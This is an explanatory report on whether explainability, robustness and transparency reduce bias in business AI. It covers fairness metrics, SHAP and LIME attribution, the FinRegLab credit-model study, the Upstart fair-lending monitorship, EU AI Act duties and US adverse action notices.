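# Explainability, robustness and transparency as remedies for bias in business AI: what they do and where they fall short

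## What is claimed for the three tools, and how bias is measured

Bias in a business AI system is a pattern in its results that disadvantages one group of people without good reason. Most of these systems are statistical models that a company trains on records of past borrowers, patients or job applicants, then uses to score new ones. Banks use the scores to decide on loans, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, employers to rank applicants, and welfare agencies to choose whose claims to investigate. Some employers now use language models, AI that reads and writes ordinary text, for part of this work. The law in many countries forbids discrimination by race, sex, age and some other characteristics, and people who share such a characteristic form a *protected group*.

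Companies, standards bodies and lawmakers have proposed three remedies for bias in business AI. *Explainability* is the ability to say why a system gave a particular output, or how it behaves in general, in terms a person can use. *Robustness* is how well a system maintains its performance, including its fairness, when inputs, wording or population change. *Transparency* is the disclosure of a system's existence, purpose, data, tests and results to users, affected people, auditors or the public. Proponents argue that a system with these properties will discriminate less than one without them.

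### Who makes the claim

IBM has promoted the idea to business customers for years. *Foundations of trustworthy AI*, an article by IBM researcher Kush Varshney, sets out five "pillars": privacy, robustness, fairness, explainability and transparency. Varshney illustrates them with a model that approves home mortgages. If the model is explainable, loan officers, applicants and regulators can each understand its decisions for their own purposes. If it is robust, it "will not completely fall apart" when a pandemic disrupts the economy. It becomes transparent when the company documents its assessments of the model and shares them with stakeholders, for instance in a factsheet for regulators and the public.

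Fairness is a separate pillar on this list, and it means that the mortgage model should not systematically favour any race, ethnicity or gender. The list does not present fairness as a result of the other pillars. That causal claim appears elsewhere in IBM's material. Gomstyn, Jonker and McGrath (2024), in *What is trustworthy AI?*, describe many models as black boxes and argue that revealing how they work lets people rely on the results while "minimizing the risks of outcomes that are biased". Kelly Churchill, in another *Foundations of trustworthy AI* article, adds that people have a right to know how an AI system reached a conclusion about their employability or credit.

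Consumer advocates defend a narrower claim that is easier to test. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, argues that people who cannot learn why a decision went against them cannot challenge it, even when it is discriminatory or wrong. On this view, an explanation gives the affected person something to act on but does not make the model fairer.

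The statements of principle are supported by limited evidence that the pillars reduce bias. A third article in IBM's series, on AI for the workforce, describes a hiring system that prompts managers to bring diverse perspectives into interviews, and reports that IBM's hiring of under-represented minorities in the US rose 20% over three years. The rise is encouraging, but a new recruiting policy or a different pool of applicants could also have produced it, so the figure alone doesn't show that the software was responsible.

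The main public framework in the United States is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. Under this framework, a trustworthy system should work reliably and safely, withstand attacks and failures, protect privacy, keep harmful bias under control, be accountable and transparent, and be possible to explain and interpret. The framework organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST says that AI systems can reduce inequitable outcomes "with proper controls" and can worsen them without such controls. It also accepts, as Gomstyn and colleagues point out, that improving one trait usually means some trade-off with another.

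According to NIST, companies adopt the framework voluntarily. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST says a revision is in progress but had not published one by early December 2026, so version 1.0 remains current. It is unclear whether the revision will keep the item on harmful bias. Bank supervisors have their own framework. The OCC (2026), which regulates US national banks, gave its examiners a guide to AI (which it calls "Super Intelligence") in credit decisions and other business, with separate components for testing, documentation and transparency.

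### How the tools are meant to work

An explanation is supposed to let someone spot a bad reason for a decision. Feature attribution, for example, estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. Suppose it shows that a short time at the current address counted heavily against an applicant whom a lender's model refused. A loan officer can then ask whether a short time at an address predicts missed payments or mostly penalises people who have recently arrived in the country. The officer still has to think of that question, because the explanation lists only "time at address", not immigration.

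Robustness testing checks whether a model's results hold when its inputs or conditions change. A tester might swap the name on a résumé, rerun a credit model on borrowers from another region, or compare results before and after a recession. If the gap between groups widens, an earlier clean result was partly luck. Gomstyn and colleagues give a medical example of the general problem, in which a sepsis-detection model did well in training but then missed more than two-thirds of cases among hospital patients.

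Much of the industry, however, uses "robustness" to mean resistance to attack. IBM's *A framework to render AI principles actionable* names the pillar "Adversarial Robustness", and Churchill defines it largely as the capacity to withstand attack. Lawyers also read the term broadly, but without considering differences between groups. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets the European requirement as resilience against disruptions to performance. A model can pass that kind of test while getting worse for a minority. For example, a model might be right 90% of the time for both groups in a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If a change in conditions raises its accuracy to 91% for A and lowers it to 81% for B, its overall accuracy is still exactly 90%. A model that turns down qualified women at the same excessive rate in every region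 also counts as robust.

Transparency lets outsiders such as journalists, regulators, rival experts and rejected applicants object to practices they would otherwise not know about. They may care about problems the company doesn't want to look for. How much they can do depends on what the company discloses. A rejected applicant can learn little about discrimination from a factsheet that gives a model's purpose and average accuracy, but might learn a lot from a table of results by group, even if the source code stays secret.

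For these tools to help anyone, several things have to happen in turn. Suppose a bank's model refuses Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances. People have to notice the gap, recognise it as unfair rather than put it down to creditworthiness, and trace it to a cause. Then someone with the authority and motive to change the model has to do so.

Correcting a bias requires someone to see it, judge it to be wrong, trace its cause, and have the authority and motive to fix it. Any of these can be missing. An employer that never records applicants' race cannot see a racial gap. A manager who sees one may believe it reflects merit. An analyst may find five inputs that could each explain it. A software vendor may know the cause but be unable to fix it because its client sets the cut-off score and does not want to change it. Explanations, tests and disclosures supply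 information, which helps with seeing, judging and tracing. Authority and motive come from other sources, such as law, contracts, money and embarrassment. Varshney compares assessing AI to inspecting a house, which a government, an owner, an insurer or a buyer may each do for different reasons. Their powers also differ, since a government can withhold the certificate of occupancy and a buyer can walk away, while a neighbour who notices a crack in the wall can only complain.

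### Where bias gets in

*Unrepresentative data* are the most familiar source of bias. If most of the past borrowers in a bank's records come from one group, the model will learn that group's repayment patterns well and everyone else's badly. More data from the other groups may fix this.

A *proxy* is an input that carries information about a protected characteristic without naming it. Postcodes are the standard example, because in many cities people of different races live in different districts. Deleting the race column from a dataset therefore does not stop a model from treating races differently, and may only make the difference harder to find. Proxies also make explanations harder to interpret, since a reviewer who sees "postcode" listed as a reason cannot tell from that alone how much of its weight reflects geography and how much reflects race.

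Bias can also come from the choice of what to predict. A company wants to know which employees are good or which patients are sick, but its records hold promotions and bills, so the model predicts those. If managers promoted men more readily, or doctors spent less on some patients who were just as ill, an accurate model will reproduce the difference. Collecting more records of the same kind or tuning the model to fit them better will not help.

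Lastly, bias can enter through a model's *use in practice*. Recruiters may overrule a low score for candidates who remind them of themselves and accept it for the rest. A firm may buy a tool built for one job and use it for another. Outputs can also feed back into the data. If a welfare agency sends investigators mainly to one district, it will find most of its fraud there, and next year's model, trained on those cases, will rate the district as higher risk.

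The source of a bias limits which fixes can work. Varshney sorts technical fixes into three kinds: adjusting the training data, constraining the training, and correcting the predictions afterwards. Reweighting the data can help when a group is scarce in it, but will not fix data that records medical bills instead of illness. No change to a model determines how a recruiter uses its scores.

### Measuring the gap

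The simplest measure of bias uses only the decisions and each applicant's group. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants who get the favourable outcome. Its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Lenders usually call this the adverse impact ratio and divide by the rate of a fixed reference group instead.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and a screening model passes 60 from A and 45 from B. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.45, so the impact ratio for B is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75. Under the *four-fifths rule*, which US federal agencies included in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Three more passes from group B would have brought the ratio to 0.8. The rule is only a screen and cannot prove or rule out unlawful discrimination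 by itself. It is based on the legal idea of *disparate impact*, which is unjustified harm to a protected group from a practice that appears neutral. Intent does not have to be proved, but an employer can still defend the test by arguing that it measures something the job requires.

The rule is a crude statistic, partly because it ignores sample size. If 12 of 20 applicants pass in one group and 9 of 20 in another, the ratio is 0.75, which fails the rule, but chance could easily produce a gap that size. With 10,000 applicants in each group, pass rates of 60% and 49% give a ratio of about 0.82, which satisfies the rule, although chance could not plausibly explain the difference of 1,100 people. The rule also ignores rejection rates. If a model passes 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, well above the threshold, yet the model rejects the second group five times as often.

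Other measures depend on whether the decisions were right. *Equal error rates* means that the model rejects the same share of the people in each group who would have done well, and passes the same share of those who would not. *Calibration* means that among people with a given score, the same share of each group turns out well. In the screening example, an applicant is "able" if they would do the job well.

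| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Passed by the model | 60 | 45 |
| Able, among those passed | 48 (80%) | 36 (80%) |
| Able, among those rejected | 8 (20%) | 11 (20%) |
| Able applicants wrongly rejected | 8 of 56 (14%) | 11 of 47 (23%) |
| Others wrongly passed | 12 of 44 (27%) | 9 of 53 (17%) |

The model is calibrated. In both groups, an applicant who passes has an 80% chance of being able, and one who is rejected has a 20% chance. A vendor could truthfully advertise this, but a lawyer for group B could also truthfully point out that able applicants from group B are over one and a half times as likely to be rejected as able applicants from group A.

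Correcting one measure worsens another. To bring B's rate of wrongful rejection down to A's 14%, the employer would need to pass about 21 more of B's low scorers. Then only about 61% of the people passed from B would be able, compared with 80% from A, so a pass would no longer mean the same thing for both groups. Meeting the four-fifths rule would take only three more passes from B, which would barely change the error rates.

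Better engineering will not remove this conflict, short of near-perfect prediction. Let *p* be the share of a group that is able, *v* the share of passed applicants who are able, *m* the share of able applicants whom the model wrongly rejects, and *f* the share of the others whom it wrongly passes. Counting heads gives

*f* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × (1 − *m*)

which Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, published in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If two groups have the same *v* and the same *m* but a different *p*, then *f* has to differ as well, unless everyone the model passes is able. In the example *p* is 0.56 for A and 0.47 for B, and that small difference is enough. Even a flawless model can fail the four-fifths rule: if 60 people in one group and 45 in the other really were able, passing exactly those people would give a ratio of 0.75.

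Somebody therefore has to choose a metric, as Varshney acknowledges in noting that each pillar has more than one, "each with differing policy consequences". Employers also rarely find out how the people they rejected would have performed, so in practice the bottom half of that table is usually guesswork. And "able" is itself a label that someone chose and recorded, with all the problems of deciding what to predict. Selection rates avoid both difficulties, which helps explain why regulators and auditors rely on them, but they do not show whether a gap is justified.

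### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes the three tools legal duties. Its heaviest obligations fall on "high-risk" systems, including those used in employment and access to essential services, as Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 10, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers (the companies that develop a system or market it under their name) to use sufficiently representative data, state their assumptions about what the data measure, examine the data for possible bias, and take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate it. Article 13 requires them to give deployers, the organisations that use the system, instructions covering its accuracy, robustness and known risks. Article 15 covers accuracy and robustness, and requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to guard against biased outputs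 feeding back into later inputs. Article 86 gives a person significantly harmed by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Articles 10, 13 and 15 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring and credit tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

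The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which artificialintelligenceact.eu lists as applying from 2 August 2026. But the provisions that class a system as high-risk start only in December 2027, so a rejected applicant may have little to invoke before then. Even after that, the high-risk rules do not apply to a hiring tool put on the market before December 2027 unless its design changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

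The duties are also limited. Providers must report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", and describe a system's explanation features only "where applicable". None of the four articles sets a numerical limit on the gap between groups or chooses between fairness measures. The Omnibus also slightly reduced public disclosure. Providers that judge their own system not to be high-risk must still enter it in an EU database, but with less information than before. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, warns that this will make such systems hard to track across countries.

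The Omnibus makes bias easier to find in one respect. Measuring a racial gap requires data on race, which European privacy law treats as specially sensitive. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. A new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, provided that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough and that the company deletes the sensitive data afterwards. The article does not require this wider group to look for bias.

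## Explaining a lending model in order to make it fairer

A lender that finds a racial gap in its approvals will want to know which of the model's inputs contribute to it. US lenders have traditionally identified the few inputs that contribute most to the gap, dropped or altered them, and checked whether the model still predicted defaults well, according to *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), an overview by FinRegLab, a US non-profit that studies financial technology. This was manageable when credit models were regressions on a few dozen inputs. Some newer models use hundreds, so lenders need separate software to explain them, and several companies now sell it.

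### How attribution divides up a score

The best-known method of feature attribution is SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations. It applies an idea that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in the early 1950s for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. In SHAP, the members are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between one applicant's score and the average score.

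SHAP calculates how much each fact about an applicant contributes to a score by averaging its effect over every order in which the facts could be learned. Suppose a lender knows nothing about an applicant, so its best guess at the score is the average. Learning the applicant's income raises the guess by 9 points, and then learning how long the applicant has held the same job raises it by 1 more. If the lender learned job tenure first, that might raise the guess by 5, and income would then add only 5, because people who stay in a job for years tend to earn more. Averaging over the two orders gives income (9 + 5) ÷ 2 = 7 points and tenure (1 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3.

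Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the general formula for the share of an input *j*, which in slightly simpler notation is

φ(*j*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *j*, and *v*(*S*) is the expected score when the lender knows only the inputs in *S*. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *j*. A model with 652 inputs has 2⁶⁵¹ such sets for each input, so SHAP software has to approximate the sum.

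Many programs also take a shortcut. They fill in an unknown input with values from the whole population, whatever the known inputs suggest about it. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, the order then stops mattering and the formula shrinks to

φ(*j*) = weight of *j* × (applicant's value of *j* − average value of *j*)

A lending model might score applicants as 0.6 × income + 0.4 × job tenure, with both inputs on a points scale. If an applicant is 20 points above average on income and 5 below on tenure, income adds 0.6 × 20 = 12 points and tenure subtracts 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the score is 10 points above average.

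An analyst can average these attributions within each group to break down the gap in scores between groups. If group A is on average 10 points ahead of group B on income and 5 points ahead on tenure, income accounts for 0.6 × 10 = 6 points of the gap and tenure for 0.4 × 5 = 2, which add up to the full gap of 8. SHAP values add up in this way for complicated models too, apart from approximation error. In this example, three-quarters of the gap is attributed to income, so the obvious next step is to remove income from the model.

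The main alternative to SHAP is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations). LIME creates many slightly altered copies of one applicant, runs them through the model, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The simple model's weights are the explanation. A cruder method, permutation importance, shuffles one input's values among applicants and measures how much the model's accuracy falls.

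### Testing the tools on credit-card applicants

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations like these help a lender build a fairer model. The researchers, from FinRegLab and Stanford University, first published results in 2022. They knew of no other independent public evaluation of commercial explanation tools for lending. Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers also tested their own versions of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, and kept each company's results anonymous. The funders included JPMorgan Chase and the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth.

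The data came from a US credit bureau and covered just over 600,000 people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The researchers trained the models on half of the records and tested them on the other half. The models predicted who would fall seriously behind on a card, have a card debt written off or go bankrupt within two years. The records did not include race, so the researchers inferred it from names and locations. They compared Black and Hispanic applicants, taken together, with non-Hispanic white applicants.

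The team built four models. Two, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 inputs. The other two, a larger neural network and XGBoost, used all 652. XGBoost is a widely used program that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Four of the companies contributed six more models of their own.

| Model | Inputs | Accuracy (AUC) | Adverse impact ratio | Standardised mean difference |
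|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| XGBoost | 652 | 0.871 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 | 0.81 | 0.55 |

AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The adverse impact ratio compares the groups' approval rates, with each model's cut-off set to give a predicted default rate of 5% among approved applicants. The standardised mean difference is the gap between the groups' average predictions, divided by the standard deviation of all predictions. Without that division, a model could look fairer just because its scores were closer together. Lenders usually regard a standardised difference of 0.2 as acceptable and 0.5 as medium to large.

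The logistic regression, whose weights anyone can read, had the worst adverse impact ratio of the four models. This result counts against the idea that a simpler model will be fairer because people can understand it. It is weak evidence about real lenders, though, because they refine their simple models over decades and put them through repeated fair-lending reviews. The study's models had not gone through this process, and Blattner and colleagues warn that these models' gaps are probably larger than those of models in use.

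### Finding the inputs behind the gap

The companies first had to list the ten inputs that contributed most to the gap in each model. Nobody knows the correct list for a model with hundreds of inputs, so the researchers tested the lists indirectly. They reweighted the test applicants until both groups had the same distribution of a listed input, such as the number of past bankruptcies, and then measured the gap again. If the input was related to the gap, the gap should shrink more than it would for an input picked at random.

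In the XGBoost model, equalising one input listed by an explanation tool raised the adverse impact ratio by 0.12 on average, against 0.04 for a random input. Equalising the top three raised it by 0.24, against 0.10. On the single-input test, tools based on SHAP beat the random choice 98% of the time, and those based on LIME or permutation importance did so 88% of the time. Tools that did not account for how heavily the model relied on each input beat it only 19% of the time. Some of these selected inputs only by how much they differed between the groups, but an input can differ greatly between groups and have almost no effect on the score.

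Even good tools produced different lists. For the two larger models, any two SHAP-based lists shared an average of only about two of their ten inputs. Lists from the most reliable tools shared nearly six. Many of the differences were between near-duplicates, such as payments 30 days late on one list and payments 60 days late on another.

Equalising bankruptcies between groups also changes everything that tends to go with bankruptcy, such as earlier missed payments. In a second test, the researchers altered only the ten listed inputs in the minority group's favour, and the results were much less consistent. For XGBoost, the standardised mean difference narrowed in about two-thirds of cases, but the adverse impact ratio, measured at a strict cut-off, improved in only 4%. The listed inputs were good markers of where the gap lay, but changing them alone often failed to close it.

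### Why removing those inputs fails

US law gives lenders a reason to look for a better model once they have found a gap. Under the disparate-impact doctrine, as Blattner and colleagues described it in 2023, a lender whose practice serves a business need, such as predicting default, can still be liable if a challenger shows that a different practice would reasonably meet the same need with a smaller gap. In lending, the different practice is often another model, called a *less discriminatory alternative*. The companies' second job was to propose such alternatives.

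Two of the proposals were to remove the inputs that contributed most to the gap. On the XGBoost model, one narrowed the gap but lost a lot of accuracy, and the other lost accuracy without narrowing the gap. Another proposal gave some training records more weight than others, which changed almost nothing, perhaps because it used only four different weights. Removing inputs sometimes looked better on the logistic regression, but part of that improvement came from replacement inputs, which the researchers had let the model select from the full list.

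In the model with two inputs, attribution assigned 6 of the 8 points to income, but removing income would reduce the gap to 2 only if the lender left the rest of the model unchanged. Lenders retrain a model after changing its inputs, and training recovers as much of the lost information as the remaining inputs allow. If income rises by an average of 1.2 points for each extra point of job tenure, tenure also serves as a proxy for income in the retrained model. Its weight rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.12, and the gap is 1.12 × 5 = 5.6.

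The lender expected to cut the gap by three-quarters but has cut it by 30%. The model has also lost accuracy, because tenure is only a rough guide to income. If income instead rose by 2 points for each point of tenure, tenure's new weight would be 1.6 and the gap would still be 8. With an even steeper relationship, removing income would widen the gap.

Here, attribution correctly described how the original model produced the gap, but the lender used that description to predict how a different model would behave. This mistake is easier to make with a real credit file, because most facts about a borrower appear in several forms. Rising card debt, for example, shows up in balances, in the share of the credit limit used, and in the trend of both over time. If the lender removes one of these, the new model can rely on the others instead.

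### How an automated search works

The other three methods let software look for alternatives. The researchers built one of them, which used *joint optimisation*. Ordinary training adjusts a model to make its prediction errors as small as possible. Joint optimisation makes a combined quantity small:

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to the gap. When λ is zero, the result is the original model. Raising λ shrinks the gap but slightly increases error. Training with many values of λ produces a range of models, from the most accurate to the most equal, and the lender picks one.

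A company's method combined this with *adversarial debiasing*, in which a second model guesses each applicant's group from the first model's predictions. Training penalises the first model when the guess is right, which pushes it towards predictions that reveal less about group membership. The third method built models without using race. It tried many combinations of inputs and training settings, and a separate compliance team measured the accuracy and gap of each result.

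All three avoid the problem with removing income because they measure the gap in the finished model. If the model relies on tenure instead of income, the gap still appears in the measurement and the search continues. They can also make small adjustments across hundreds of inputs, whereas a person working from a list of ten would make a few large ones.

When they started from XGBoost, the three methods gave broadly similar results. The starting models approved about 56% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 78% of white applicants, a ratio of roughly 0.72, when the cut-off was a predicted chance of default below 20%. The fairest alternative from each method raised the minority approval rate by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points and the white approval rate by 2, 0 and 8, which brought the ratios to about 0.83, 0.86 and 0.88. A less drastic alternative raised the ratio to about 0.8 and lowered the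 AUC from 0.87 to 0.85.

Leniency probably explains part of the 20-point rise, because that method approved more people in both groups, and a lender can raise its adverse impact ratio just by becoming more lenient. In the same study, the original models reached a ratio of 0.8 when the cut-off was loosened to between 30% and 40%. The other two methods barely changed white approvals, so leniency does not explain much of their improvement.

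The alternatives had drawbacks for borrowers as well as the lender. They refused fewer people who would have repaid, but among Black and Hispanic applicants the rate of approving people who went on to default rose by 7, 8 and 16 percentage points. Default damages a person's credit record and can leave them worse off than a refusal would have. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much an extra repaid loan helps and how much an extra default hurts. Neither the adverse impact ratio nor AUC measures these effects.

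The researchers also tried the alternatives on a second set of applicants, drawn more heavily from areas with many Black and Hispanic households. The minority share rose from about 20% to 28%, and the difference in default rates between the groups rose from 9 to 15 percentage points. Accuracy fell and gaps mostly widened, although some of the simpler models had a smaller gap than before by the standardised mean difference. The alternatives kept most of their advantage over the original models. No single method was best in every case. Each tended to do best on the fairness measure it targeted, so a lender that picks a search method also picks a definition of fairness, perhaps without noticing.

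Joint optimisation and adversarial debiasing raise a legal difficulty because US law generally forbids lenders to consider race in credit decisions. Both methods use race during training, even though the finished model never sees an applicant's race. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, a 2021 review, therefore judged that such methods were unlikely to be acceptable, and preferred searches over inputs and settings. By 2023, FinRegLab found lenders more comfortable with letting their compliance teams use the methods, though not the staff who first build the models. Withholding race data may do less harm than lenders fear. When Blattner and colleagues withheld it for the second set of applicants, the automated tools still found good alternatives, losing only one or two more points of AUC for the same fairness.

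### What attribution can miss

A list of inputs can also mislead when nobody removes anything, partly because people easily mistake an input's attribution for how much the input matters. Attribution measures how far the input moved a score away from the average. An applicant with exactly average income has an attribution of 0.6 × 0 = 0 for income under the linear formula, yet one more point of income would raise that applicant's score by 0.6, the same as for anyone else. An analyst can avoid the confusion in a linear model by looking up the weight, but a model made of hundreds of decision trees has no such weight.

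Complicated models also rely on combinations of inputs. In a hypothetical example from FinRegLab, late mortgage payments signal far more risk when the mortgage is large. SHAP divides the effect of such a pair between the two inputs, and existing techniques cannot directly identify the combination. Two inputs might together be a close proxy for race even though neither is on its own, and a ranking of single inputs would not reveal this.

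Popoola and Sheppard argue more broadly that no explanation added after training can certify that a model reasons about two groups in the same way. They describe two applicants who match on everything except their group. Both get the loan, but the explanations show the model penalising one more heavily for debt and rewarding the other more for income. They argue that data on a model's inputs and outputs cannot establish whether group membership caused that difference unless one makes assumptions about what causes what. This argument does not extend to the model's results, because a lender can measure the gap in approvals by counting them, without any explanation. Popoola and Sheppard also cite studies showing that a company can make its explanations look innocent while its model discriminates.

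Explanations can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how often the simple model behind an explanation gave the same answer as the complicated model it was explaining. They trained two types of model on each of four standard datasets, which covered income, law students, hospital patients and criminal defendants. In five of the eight tests of LIME, accuracy for the worst-served group was less than one percentage point below the average. But for a neural network predicting which law students would pass the bar exam, the explanations for one racial group were 21.4 points less accurate than the average.

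SHAP showed no gaps between groups when it used every input. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to a few inputs, but most people want short explanations. Refused borrowers in the US, for example, usually get no more than about four reasons. The minority group did not always get the worst explanations, so a lender cannot guess in advance which group's explanations will be least reliable. The study gives lenders reason to check their explanations by group, but it does not show how large a gap they would find, because none of its datasets contained loan applications and the 21.4-point gap was by far the largest for LIME.

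### What attribution is still good for

Attribution is easiest to defend in fair lending as a guide to where to search for a fairer model. The 2021 review suggests that developers remove inputs that add a lot to the gap but little to accuracy, and bring in inputs that add a lot to accuracy but little to the gap. This differs from removing the biggest contributors to the gap, which in a typical credit model are also among the best predictors, so removing them greatly reduces accuracy. An input that adds one point to an eight-point gap and almost nothing to accuracy is a much better candidate for removal. Some of the review's authors worked for H2O.ai or SolasAI, which sell tools of this kind, but the advice is consistent with the later experiment, in which removing the largest contributors failed and broad searches succeeded.

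Attribution can also expose plain errors. Credit files have many blank fields, which developers often fill with a number such as 0 or −1, as Blattner and colleagues did. Suppose a model learns to lower people's scores when a particular field is blank, and that field is usually blank for recent immigrants because their credit history is in another country. An automated search might shrink the resulting gap without revealing its cause. Attribution lists would show the blank field near the top for many refused immigrants, and someone who knew the data could work out why and collect the missing history.

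The experiment left little room for this sort of judgement. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs, so company staff could not always tell what those inputs were. One company limited its search to the inputs it could identify, which excluded some important ones. With full information, a skilled analyst might have replaced an input with a better one, as lenders did when they began to use the ratio of debt to income instead of income alone. Blattner and colleagues say only that explanations failed to produce fairer models when companies used them "mechanically". Their results are good evidence against deleting the top few inputs on a list, but much weaker evidence about what an expert could do with the same list and time to study it.

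Lenders also have a legal reason to keep looking at individual inputs. FinRegLab notes that they sometimes exclude an input because it tracks race so closely that a court might see it as a pretext for intentional discrimination. A model with a small gap in approvals could still contain such an input, and a search based only on accuracy and the gap might not remove it.

### The search for an alternative at Upstart

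Upstart, a US financial technology company, went through this process for its AI lending model with an outside monitor. The law firm Relman Colfax examined the model from 2020 to 2024 under an agreement with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, and the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group. The firm's fourth and last public report was *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

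The monitor of Upstart's lending model found no evidence that any variable was acting as a close proxy for a protected group, and no gaps in pricing, but it did find that the model approved Black applicants less often, according to Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), a joint statement by the three parties. A review of the variables alone would have missed the difference in approvals.

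The gap did not prove that Upstart had broken the law. In its second report, in November 2021, Relman Colfax explained that it measured approvals without adjusting for differences in creditworthiness. Under its method, a gap that was large enough to matter and unlikely to be chance required a search for less discriminatory alternatives. By the third report, in September 2022, the monitor had found one that would probably have been viable. But Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, so Relman Colfax recommended running the same search on the company's current and future models. Companies that frequently update their models will keep running into this problem unless they make the search part of building each new version.

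The final round ended in an "impasse", according to the joint statement. The monitor proposed another alternative model, which Upstart rejected, saying it would reduce accuracy by an unacceptable amount. Upstart proposed its own alternative, which it said could substantially narrow the approval gap, but the monitor did not validate that claim. The joint statement also says that Upstart had adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations.

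Upstart's concern was reasonable, since a less accurate model means more defaults, more refusals of people who would have repaid, or both. But in a passage of its final report quoted in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024), the monitor calls the issue "critical" and criticises Upstart's assumption that an alternative is viable only if its performance exactly equals the original's, regardless of uncertainty. Developers normally choose the original model because it scored highest on accuracy, so almost any alternative will score at least slightly lower. Requiring exact equality would therefore exclude nearly all alternatives, including some whose shortfall is too small to distinguish from chance.

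FinRegLab reported in 2023 that US regulatory guidance set no threshold for how much accuracy a lender should be willing to give up for a fairer model, and described one suggestion for setting one. Many lenders already set a target range for a model's accuracy when they approve it for use. If a lender would accept any AUC between 0.85 and 0.88 for ordinary business purposes, then a fairer model at 0.86 would count as a viable alternative, and the lender could not reject it just because the current model scores 0.87.

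## Reasons given to refused borrowers, and what group data show

In 1976, Congress gave refused credit applicants in the US the right to know the reasons. It did so by amending the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which it had passed in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. The amendments also extended the ban to race, age and several other characteristics. Some lenders were already scoring applicants by formula, so this is probably the oldest legal duty to explain automated decisions. In its report on the amendments, a Senate committee argued that lenders would be deterred from discriminating only if they knew they would have to explain their decisions. The committee also hoped that applicants would learn how to improve their credit and would catch lenders' mistakes.

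Under Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice, a refusal is called an *adverse action* and the letter that follows is called an *adverse action notice*. A lender has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision after receiving all the information it normally considers. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

### How a score becomes a list of reasons

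The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency mainly responsible for Regulation B, explains what counts as a reason in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender that uses a credit score must name factors the score actually contains, and may not leave out a main one because it seems odd. For example, a lender that refuses a loan because of the age of the applicant's car must say so, even if the connection to repayment is unclear. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

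The CFPB describes two ways of choosing which reasons to give a refused applicant, and accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The average can come from all applicants or only from those who scored at or just above the pass mark. In the invented example below, an applicant has 175 points and needs 200.

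| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who barely passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 60 | 76 (16 short) | 64 (4 short) |
| Card balances | 40 | 50 (10 short) | 49 (9 short) |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 33 (13 short) | 33 (13 short) |
| Income | 55 | 58 (3 short) | 56 (1 short) |
| Total | 175 | 217 | 202 |

This applicant falls furthest below applicants as a whole on payment record and length of credit history, but furthest below those who barely passed on length of credit history and card balances. A lender that gives two reasons could lawfully list either pair in its letter. For a score that just adds up points, the comparison with all applicants is the same calculation as linear SHAP. Lenders with more complicated models can also use feature attribution to choose the reasons they give.

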